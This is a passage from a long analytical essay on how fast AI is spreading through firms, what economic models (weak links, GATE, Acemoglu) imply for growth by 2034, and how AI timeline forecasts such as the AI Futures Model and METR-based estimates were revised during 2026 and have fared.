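The networks have clearly sped up access. On the curve used above for the Census figures, AI use is spreading more than three times as fast as electric motors spread through factories after 1899. This comparison overstates AI's lead, because David measured the motors' share of all factory power, while the Census Bureau counts any use of AI at all. Among the small firms using AI in Goldman's survey, 54% had AI features inside software such as their accounting package, but only 18% used agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's answer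 that meaningful integration takes time even when everyone has instant access, as daily.dev's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* summarizes it.

Whether AI can install itself depends on the systems it has to connect to. In a study of one company, AI raised developers' output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the gain was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. The insurer's claims database resembles the older repositories, so coding agents currently help least with the slowest part of integration. They may improve at this work faster than at most other tasks, because a developer can test whether a rewritten database gives the same answers as the old one. Replacing one AI tool with another is already easy. The company in the study introduced Claude Code in July 2025 and had retired its previous main tool by February 2026.

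There is less evidence on new firms. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms use AI more, and the rise in new apps suggests that AI makes it easier to start a software business. But few of those apps have found many users, and in the Census data the biggest firms are well ahead in using AI. A new insurer would also need a license, capital to pay claims, and customers. If an insurer built around AI had 1% of the market in 2028 and doubled its share every year, it would have 64% in 2034. If its share grew 50% a year, which would still be remarkable, it would have 11%. New firms could have an effect sooner if the fear of losing customers led established firms to reorganize.

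AI will probably spread through firms in years, rather than the decades electricity took, at least in office work. The early view is weakest where it treats an AI agent as a remote employee whom a firm can simply hire, because remote employees already know how to ask for a password and whom to contact when it doesn't work.

### Jobs so far

Few firms have cut staff because of AI. Bonney and colleagues estimate that 2% of US firms have, though cuts were more common where firms used AI in more functions and invested more in it. In McKinsey's survey, 14% of respondents at organizations using AI said it had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year. A year earlier, 32% had expected this, and now 39% expect it for the coming year. If the result falls short of expectations by the same proportion, about 17% will report a smaller workforce next year.

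Firms have been much better at predicting their own use of AI than how soon it will replace workers, which they evidently overestimate. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI in the first half of 2026, and the Census figure for late June was 21.7%.

The effect on young workers looks larger. In an August 2026 update titled *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This can happen without layoffs if firms hire fewer beginners, which is consistent with how few firms report cuts. AI may not be the only cause. Technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and cut back when interest rates rose, and many of the beginners they stopped hiring would have been programmers.

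### Work that needs a person

In some occupations, an AI system could be good enough for years without replacing anyone. A company generally needs a licensed lawyer to represent it in court, and in the United States an insurer needs a qualified actuary to sign an opinion on its reserves. Employers keep people in other jobs because customers want a human, as many do for a therapist or nursery teacher. An insurer might also find that customers whose houses have just burned down want to talk to a person.

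Radiology shows that job numbers in such fields can be a poor guide to the technology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016. Doctors still take responsibility for the diagnosis, and a hospital that can read scans faster may order more of them.

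Nothing similar protects translators, copywriters, bookkeepers, programmers or the clerks who draft the insurer's letters. Their employers can replace them as soon as AI is good and cheap enough, and most customers would never know. Much of the work around a protected job is unprotected too. The law requires an actuary to sign the opinion but sets no minimum number of analysts to prepare the figures.

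### What slow adoption says about capability

The survey results from 2026 are weak evidence about what AI will be able to do by 2034. Firms could not have adopted a system that replaces the fraud department, because none exists yet. Flat profits show that current systems, as firms now use them, have not made most organizations noticeably richer. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but argues that AI could still prove unlike any earlier technology.

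Slow adoption is stronger evidence about what AI can currently do in jobs where nothing requires a person. If a system could already do a translator's or bookkeeper's whole job at half the cost, some employers would have adopted it, and their competitors would have had to follow within a few years. If such jobs survive in large numbers long after AI companies claim to have automated them, the claims are probably wrong. Equally slow adoption by courts or hospitals would be very weak evidence, because much of their work must be done by a person whatever AI can do.

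The delay that matters most for the 2034 forecast is the one between the capability arriving and firms adopting it widely. If that delay is three years, the capability would have to exist by 2029 for firms to adopt it widely by 2032, in time for output statistics to show the effect. If firms have already spent years connecting weaker agents and the delay is only one year, 2031 would be early enough. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption takes decades, even a system released tomorrow would come too late to transform the economy by 2034, even though it could do most of the insurer's work.

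## How much economic growth automation would bring

When people need two things together, a shortage of one limits how much they gain from having more of the other. For this reason, national output might barely change even if every insurer in the country adopted AI by 2032. An AI agent could settle the claim for a burned-down house in a minute, but the family would still have to wait for a builder.

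Economists call a related pattern Baumol's cost disease. When an industry quickly becomes more productive, its prices fall, and a growing share of spending goes to industries that improve more slowly. As an economy automates, its growth therefore depends increasingly on what it hasn't automated. Jones and Tonetti (2026) give computers as an example in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%.

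### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that limit output "weak links". They build on a 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In that paper, such bottlenecks can restrain growth, but growth can still explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices almost instantly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will not speed up much until machines take over the vast majority of the weak links.

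A short formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose AI makes some tasks free and unlimited, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of current spending that goes to those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, as in the constant-elasticity formula for researchers and compute. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the gain is 1/(1−s). The growth rates in the table are in addition to ordinary growth.

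| Share of tasks made free | Gain in output, σ = 0.5 | Extra yearly growth over 8 years | Extra yearly growth over 20 years | Gain in output, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02x | 0.25% | 0.1% | 1.01x |
| A third | 1.5x | 5.2% | 2.0% | 1.19x |
| Half | 2x | 9.1% | 3.5% | 1.35x |
| Nine tenths | 10x | 33% | 12% | 2.7x |

Software makes up about 2% of US output, so on this calculation unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. That understates what AI could do, because free software would also help firms automate other work, which would raise s. The second row is more relevant to the question about 2034 because it covers all the work that someone could do remotely at a computer, which Jones and Tonetti roughly put at a third of output.

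The formula also assumes that the people who used to do the automated tasks contribute nothing afterwards. If they and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, the gain at σ = 0.5 would be squared. Automating half the economy would then quadruple output, and automating a third would multiply it by 2.25. The real gain would be smaller, because some of the insurer's former claims clerks won't be good at roofing. Automating all desk work over eight years would give extra growth of 5% a year if the displaced workers and equipment contributed nothing, and 11% a year if they did the remaining tasks equally well.

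Either figure would be extraordinary for a rich country, but both are far below the 30% a year that Cotra's definition requires. AI that did only desk work could therefore transform most offices by 2034 without meeting her definition, unless tasks substitute for one another much more easily than σ = 0.5 implies.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the spread of automation. In their account, automation raises growth mainly because machines improve faster than people, so productivity at a task grows faster once a machine takes it over. They estimate that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth since then would have been lost.

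The paper calibrates one simulation to US business as a whole and another to the computer industry, where machines have improved much faster. In the first, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, growth in income per person passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Growth in the second simulation is still far below 30% in 2034, even though it starts at 4.2%, about twice the actual rate.

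These results depend on a shaky measurement. To estimate how much work businesses had automated, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines were doing in each period. They call this measurement "heroic". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT's answers implied, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

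Their model also bases the pace of automation on history, which people who expect early transformative AI dispute. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Jones, gives 13% as the growth rate for 2040 in his fastest scenario. The post's own forecast is at least 30%, based on automation happening earlier. A forecaster who accepts Jones's account of weak links can still expect explosive growth if they think AI will soon eliminate nearly all of them.

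### When output can buy workers

An economy can build more machines but cannot quickly produce more people, so each extra machine has fewer workers to use it and adds less output than the last. The case for explosive growth is that AI and robots could remove this constraint. If they could do nearly every job, a country could add workers by spending its output on more chips and robots. Twice as many machines would then produce about twice as much, and the larger output could buy still more machines.

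In such an economy, growth depends on how quickly machines pay for themselves:

growth rate = share of output invested × (output / capital) − depreciation

Jones and Tonetti use figures of 20% of output for investment, 5% a year for depreciation, and 2.5 years of output for the capital stock. With these figures, an economy that replaced people with machines only as productive as today's capital would grow 3% a year. For growth of 30% with the same investment rate and depreciation, capital would have to produce its own value in output in about seven months. If the country invested 40% of its output, capital could take about 14 months to do so.

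Chips could plausibly meet that standard, because each generation does more work for the same money. Buildings, roads and power stations take much longer to pay for themselves, and their share of the capital stock would grow as chips got cheaper, which is another case of Baumol's problem. Scarce land and minerals could also slow growth even if machines did all the work. According to the literature review in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if AI that can broadly replace human labor exists.

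### Epoch AI's growth model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) turns this argument into a simulation of the world economy. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which lets AI perform more tasks and runs more "digital workers". These workers produce output alongside people and ordinary capital, and part of that output goes back into AI. A hypothetical planner, who knows how the simulated economy works, chooses the investment that is best for consumers over time.

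With its standard settings, the model produces growth of more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI that can do 50% to 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho, who worked on the model, write in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that they were surprised so little automation could produce such fast growth. They then added uncertainty for investors, prevented displaced workers from moving to other tasks, and assumed that AI developers capture only part of the value they create. With these changes, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

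GATE's results differ from Jones and Tonetti's partly because GATE's standard setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. In the formula for free tasks, automating half the economy multiplies output by 2.9 at the higher value and by 1.35 at the lower one. Jones and Tonetti base their choice on estimates of how easily firms have substituted capital for labor, which range from 0.3 to 0.7, and they argue that substituting one task for another must be harder. Nobody has measured how easily tasks substitute for one another when AI can do most office work.

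GATE's near-term results are clearly wrong. It gives 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Andrey Fradkin and Seth Benzell put the chance of such growth at about one in a thousand. According to the model, the world should also have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, but actual spending was still approaching $1 trillion a year later. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little, but acknowledge that the model may be missing something investors can see.

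Fradkin and Benzell object most to how the model translates compute into automation. It assumes an S-shaped curve, for which they see little justification. It also uses one elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, so it treats trimming hedges and driving a bus as no harder to substitute for each other than any other two tasks. In a generally favorable review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub adds that the relationship between people and AI will change as AI improves, but the model keeps it fixed.

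The model's most important assumption for 2034 is that AI can replace people in every task without robots, which Epoch AI acknowledges is unrealistic. Without that assumption, human labor would still limit physical work, such as how fast a builder can replace a burned-down house. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, also lists omissions that make the model too cautious. The main one is that the model leaves out AI speeding up research outside computing. The model gives good reason to think growth could accelerate well before full automation, but little evidence about when.

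### The low estimates

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which appeared in a journal in 2025. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, which for small changes gives:

gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu found that AI would raise productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labor and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. This result depends mainly on the share of tasks AI does. MIT Sloan reports that he expected AI to profitably do only about 5% of tasks within the decade, which implies an average cost saving of about 13% on those tasks. If AI instead did half of all tasks at half the cost, multiplying the share of tasks by the saving would give a productivity gain of 25%. An exact calculation, with an elasticity of substitution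 between tasks (σ) of 0.5, would give 37%, or about 3.2% a year.

The 5% figure looks too low as an estimate of what AI will be able to do, since models already handle most of the text tasks that Mertens and colleagues tested, at least to a minimal standard. It is more defensible as an estimate of what firms will find profitable, since they also have to pay for checking and integration. But executives in the October 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues already credited AI with raising productivity by about 0.2% a year. That is about three times Acemoglu's annual rate, though the executives' guesses may be too high and use a different measure of productivity.

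*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's calculation leaves out the ways AI is most likely to raise growth, such as by speeding up research. The objection to its scope is fair. His estimate is reasonable for modest savings on a small set of tasks, but it is not evidence that AI will be limited to those tasks.

Other economists get larger effects from similar methods. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate by Aghion and Simon Bunel of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, based on the tasks that GPT-4 could do with suitable software around it. The OECD's range for labor productivity is 0.4 to 1.3 points. Even an extra 1.3 points a year for eight years would raise output by only 11%.

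### Research or ordinary work?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of AI's economic value will come from automating work across the economy rather than from speeding up research. If research were the main source, a small number of automated scientists might raise growth before AI could do most jobs. Erdil and Barnett calculate that formal research and development (R&D) accounts for about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9% yearly growth in US labor productivity since 1988, or roughly a fifth. Better equipment accounts for about half, and much of the rest comes from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

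Automating labor in general has much more potential to raise output than automating R&D alone. A 1% increase in labor raises US output by about 0.6%, which Erdil and Barnett think is around five times the effect of a 1% increase in R&D. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labor in general as on labor for research. Research is also hard to automate completely. Erdil and Barnett judged that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They argue that by the time AI can do all of these tasks, it will already have taken over many jobs that are more routine.

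The main reply is that these statistics undervalue research. A company that invents something captures only part of the benefit, so low R&D spending does not prove that research has little value. Erdil and Barnett accept that this is possible, but answer that even if research caused all productivity growth, a 1% increase in R&D spending would raise output by about 0.3%, half as much as a 1% increase in labor would.

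Events in 2026 fit their view of the economy better than their view of the order in which automation will happen. AI research has been among the first kinds of work to change, while few firms elsewhere have cut staff because of AI. But AI research doesn't need physical materials such as tissue samples, as medical research often does, and faster progress in it raises national output mainly by producing AI that can do other jobs. Broad automation can also raise output sooner, which matters for a 2034 forecast. A new drug or battery that AI invents in 2032 would still need trials or factories, whereas an agent that can draft claims letters is useful as soon as an insurer connects it to its systems.

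### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts of US economic growth. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the respondents included 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organizations, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public. The median forecast in every group was about 2.5% a year, compared with official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

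On average, the economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their cost and reliability. Even in the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecast was only 3.5% growth by 2050. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55%, and the wider group of experts attributed about half of that decline to AI.

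Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long run mostly because they differ on what capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they differ on how fast AI will improve. The survey by Sacher and colleagues suggested nearly the opposite, probably because they asked about people's own jobs and unemployment over a few years rather than national statistics in 2050.

The 3.5% forecast is hard to reconcile with its own scenario. If growth ran at 3.5% instead of 1.7% for 20 years from 2030, output would be about 42% higher. The formula for free tasks gives the same gain from automating 30% of the economy if σ is 0.5, or 56% of it if σ is 0.3, assuming the displaced workers do no other work. The economists may expect law, custom and slow adoption to keep AI out of much of the work it could do. They cited adoption lags, infrastructure and the history of earlier technologies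 for their overall forecasts. If those delays proved shorter than they were for electricity, the scenario would imply considerably faster growth than the economists predicted.

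## What forecasters predict, how they reach it and how accurate they have been

Economists can estimate how much growth a given kind of AI would bring, but forecasts of when it will arrive must come from others. The most detailed public forecast of this kind is the AI Futures Model, released at the end of 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027.

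### How the AI Futures Model works

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) simulates a leading AI company. Its inputs are the company's compute, its human researchers, the recent trend in AI performance, and the forecaster's guesses about how hard the remaining steps will be. The model divides the path into three stages.

The first ends with the Automated Coder (AC), which can replace the company's entire coding staff. The original version extrapolates METR's time horizons, and the forecaster guesses how long a horizon an AC would need. The model uses that guess to calculate how much effective compute an AC requires and when the company will have it. The date moves later if growth in compute or hiring slows, and earlier as AI speeds up research. The model can also assume that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the one before. The argument for this is that an AI better than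 people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches.

The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which has the research taste of the best human researcher and so makes the human staff unnecessary. Its arrival date depends on how good AI's research taste is when the AC arrives, how fast that taste improves, and how much a shortage of compute for experiments limits the benefit of automated coding.

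In the third stage, AI improves itself without human help. Progress keeps accelerating if AI's taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find. Along the way, AI becomes Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could therefore do all of the insurer's desk work. The group acknowledges that the model converts skill at AI research into skill at everything else only very roughly, which matters a great deal for a forecast about ordinary firms.

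Data support only some of the model's parameters. Forecasters supply ranges for the rest, and the software runs many simulations with values from those ranges. The forecasters then adjust the result by hand. With Eli Lifland's parameters, the median date for the AC was late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and companies might run short of data. He gave a 10% chance that the AC would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2085.

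The choice of equations can affect a forecast as much as the parameters. The AI Futures Project's previous model put a similar milestone in 2027 or 2028, and the new one put it in 2032. Most of the difference came from changing how the model represents AI's help with research, and less came from new evidence. The physicist titotal had already objected that the earlier model lacked both a strong conceptual justification and validation against existing data. The group answered in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that it had never asked people to trust the model completely. That reply is fair, but a median that moves by several years when the equations change supports only a wide range of dates.

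### The revisions of 2026

| Month in 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January | AC in late 2029 | AC in 2032 |
| April | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 |
| August | SAR around the end of 2028 | SAR around 2030 |
| November | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. After METR enlarged its task set and tested new models, the forecasters shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years of human work to one. This second change was a new guess about what an AC requires rather than a measurement of progress, and it alone brings the AC forward by about six months if horizons double every four months.

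In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to estimate how far away the AC is. One uses the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times more productive AI makes the company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

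months until the AC = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the current uplift, U is the uplift an AC would provide, and d is the number of months u − 1 takes to double. Kokotajlo's estimates were 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for d. The table starts from mid-August 2026 and changes one number at a time.

| Assumption | Months | Date of the AC |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 | May 2028 |
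| Current uplift of 4, as Anthropic's staff reported | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.04, roughly his lower bound | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| AC requires an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The current uplift should be the easiest of the three numbers to find out, but the date shifts by two and a half years depending on which plausible value is used.

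Methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have subconsciously picked values that confirmed their views, though they tried not to look at the results first.

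Starting with the August post, the forecasts explicitly assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier forecasts were unclear about whether they allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down.

### The November update

METR's report on Anthropic changed the group's forecasts more than any other evidence. METR's central estimates were that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. From these, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That speed-up came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before the update, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive one, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%.

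The group then estimated the SAR's date in several ways.

| Method | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress until AI has the necessary research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labor uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability-index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
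| Tom Davidson's simple model, if AI can accelerate without more hardware | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

After weighing these, all the authors expected the SAR to arrive in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

The six methods are not fully independent. Most rely on METR's report or on figures from Anthropic, so a single error about one company could shift nearly all of their dates. Several also leave out any further acceleration from automation, which would make their dates too late.

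The February 2027 result deserves the least weight. To get it, the group kept only the simulations that matched the speed-up METR had found. Very few did, and those combine unusual guesses. In the typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which Halstead cited in August, put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on research questions with checkable answers. But models designed useless evaluations for METR, which suggests they have worse taste in open-ended work. The group's model gave the speed-up METR found less than a 4% chance, yet it seems to have happened, so the model may simply be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake and reached no firm conclusion. They also made the simulations match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, which moved the date later.

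The no-slowdown condition matters too, now that company leaders are calling for a slower pace. If someone accepts a 50% chance of TED-AI before 2028 without a slowdown, but thinks a substantial slowdown is 30% likely and would cut the chance to 10%, their overall estimate should be 38% (0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%). The condition matters less for 2034, because a system that would have arrived in 2027 would still arrive in 2029 after a two-year delay.

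### Objections to a 2027 date

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the most important objection to relying on METR's study of how far AI has automated AI research. People who expect transformative AI late often grant that AI research could be automated soon. They doubt that transformative AI would soon follow, because an AI that is superhuman at AI research may still need data from other fields that it cannot collect quickly. METR's report contains no evidence on this point, so it should not change their minds about it.

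He is right about what the report covers, and his objection seriously weakens the 35% to 65% estimate for TED-AI before 2028. The objection matters less for a 2034 deadline, because a SAR that arrived in 2027 would have seven years to get the missing data.

Davidson similarly now thinks automated research is much more likely to arrive soon, but that an intelligence explosion is only moderately more likely to follow. He is cautious partly because some algorithmic advances may appear only on larger computers.

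Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at "not so far under 50%." He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many of the November updates were late corrections, because the companies had been describing the acceleration for months. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, less than Anthropic had already reported in September.

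### Other forecasts

Few other forecasters publish a probability for 2034, but a median date at least shows which side of 50% it falls on.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Condition | Forecast | Chance by end of 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every desk occupation | AGI arrives by 2100 (80% likely) | Median 2050 | Below 40% |
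| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | AGI arrives by 2100 | Median 2047 | Below 50% |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | No major disruption to science | Median 2042 | Below 50% |
| The same survey | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | None | Median 2098 | Below 50% |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site, July 2026 | First general AI system, which must pass several set tests | None | Median October 2032 | Above 50% |
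| Epoch AI's GATE model, median settings | AGI | None | 2034 | About 50% |
| Andrej Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents that work like employees | None | About a decade | Not published |
| Anthropic, 2025 | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields | None | By early 2027 | Not published |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | AC | Fastest feasible progress | 60% by January 2030 | 80% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35% to 65% before 2028 | At least 35% to 65% |

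The 40% figure for LEAP's experts comes from multiplying their 80% chance of AGI this century by the 50% chance that it comes by 2050. Their true figure for 2034 must be well below 40%, since 2034 is 16 years earlier.

The forecasts differ partly because they define their milestones differently. An AC might be unable to do most of the insurer's work, while LEAP's AGI could do far more than that. Someone who believed both forecasts should expect AI to become able to automate most of a firm's work sometime between the two forecast dates.

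The forecasts were also made at different times. All but the one in the last row predate METR's November report, and the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts answered when the best models' time horizons were under an hour. Nobody knows what those researchers would say today, but they might not change their forecasts as much as the AI Futures Project did, because many of them do not base their forecasts on METR's measurements.

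Forecasters disagree more deeply over which evidence to use. Hanania observes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who consider AI a normal technology look at market indicators, while those who expect it to transform or destroy the world listen to people inside the industry. Markets and employment figures can't show what an unreleased model can do, and rising benchmark scores don't show whether an insurer can use the model. People who follow the same trends can also trust them to different degrees. Halstead's version of the model gave the AC nearly a 90% chance by January 2035, but he lowered it to 80% because he thought the model was too confident.

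### How past forecasts turned out

Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He later checked his own and other people's predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which includes these comparisons.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
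| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's revenue, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion a year | About $65 billion |
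| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

Most people's forecasts on the first two questions were lower than Todd's, so they missed by even more. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it. Todd estimates that what they predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months.

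The forecasters' largest error was about mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Mathematicians may need years to confirm the proof, but according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of less famous open problems by October. This is a good reason to suspect that the survey's dates for AI replacing human workers are also too late. It doesn't justify making them 28 years earlier, because proofs are unusually easy to check.

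Forecasters were more accurate about the economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees there has been none. Their overall record suggests moving the capability date earlier, but not moving the output date by as much.

The track record also provides less independent evidence than the number of questions suggests, because misjudging one trend can make many forecasts wrong. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, and forecasters who had made the same compromise underestimated progress on many questions. If progress slows in 2027, they could all overestimate it.

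The AI Futures Project has also graded *AI 2027*. In April it estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at 70% to 90%. At 75%, the AC would arrive in mid-2027. The grade depends heavily on the measures and data used. Speed-up from AI was one of the measures furthest behind the scenario in August, but after METR's report the group put it five months ahead. The scenario was wrong that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026. Naam rates the scenario much lower, calculating that it overestimated the length of real tasks AI could now complete by a factor of more than 100. Both assessments can be right, because the group graded mainly benchmarks, revenue and inputs, while Naam looked at everyday work inside OpenAI and Google.

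Forecasts of fast progress have also been wrong. Ryan Greenblatt had thought there were reasonable arguments for very rapid progress in 2025, which might have produced a 50% time horizon of eight hours by that August, but GPT-5 reached only 3.6 hours. He has since made an underestimate as well. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that models' horizons on large software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check are about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected them to be four times as long.

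Older predictions have a worse reputation, which some of them deserve. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI for 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg compared computers with the brain, as Moravec had, and predicted AGI for the late 2020s, which now looks much better.

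Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which had a median of 2050, shows how one weak input can make a careful model inaccurate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that she came close on companies' spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at the first rate and 243-fold at the second. Cotra said at the time that she had done very little research on the rate of algorithmic progress.

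### Selective memory and incentives

People can easily pick a track record that suits their argument. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* lists Moravec among the early forecasters whose predictions have held up well, which is true only if we count his second date and ignore his first. Skeptics are just as selective when they cite Simon but leave out the researchers who expected a famous open problem to remain unsolved until 2054.

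The next test of these forecasts will probably come in 2027. Zvi warns in *AI #194* that if the year passes quietly, some people will say that everyone who thought superintelligence was possible has been discredited. He compares this to the 2016 US election, when Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a real chance and others gave him 1%. If Clinton had won, Silver would have deserved to lose only a little credibility.

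Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives TED-AI before 2028 a 50% chance and another gives it 5%. If it does not arrive by then, the first person scores 0.25 and the second scores 0.0025. If it does, the first still scores 0.25 and the second scores about 0.90. One question is too few to show who is the better forecaster.

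An unhedged prediction is easier to judge. Anthropic's date for powerful AI is now weeks or months away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction, worked out what would count as success, and judged that success unlikely. That judgment looks right, given how often Anthropic's best models still fall short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. Todd's rule for company leaders would turn a two-year prediction made in early 2025 into a range from early 2027 to early 2031. But he derived the rule from six-month predictions, and it may not hold for longer ones.

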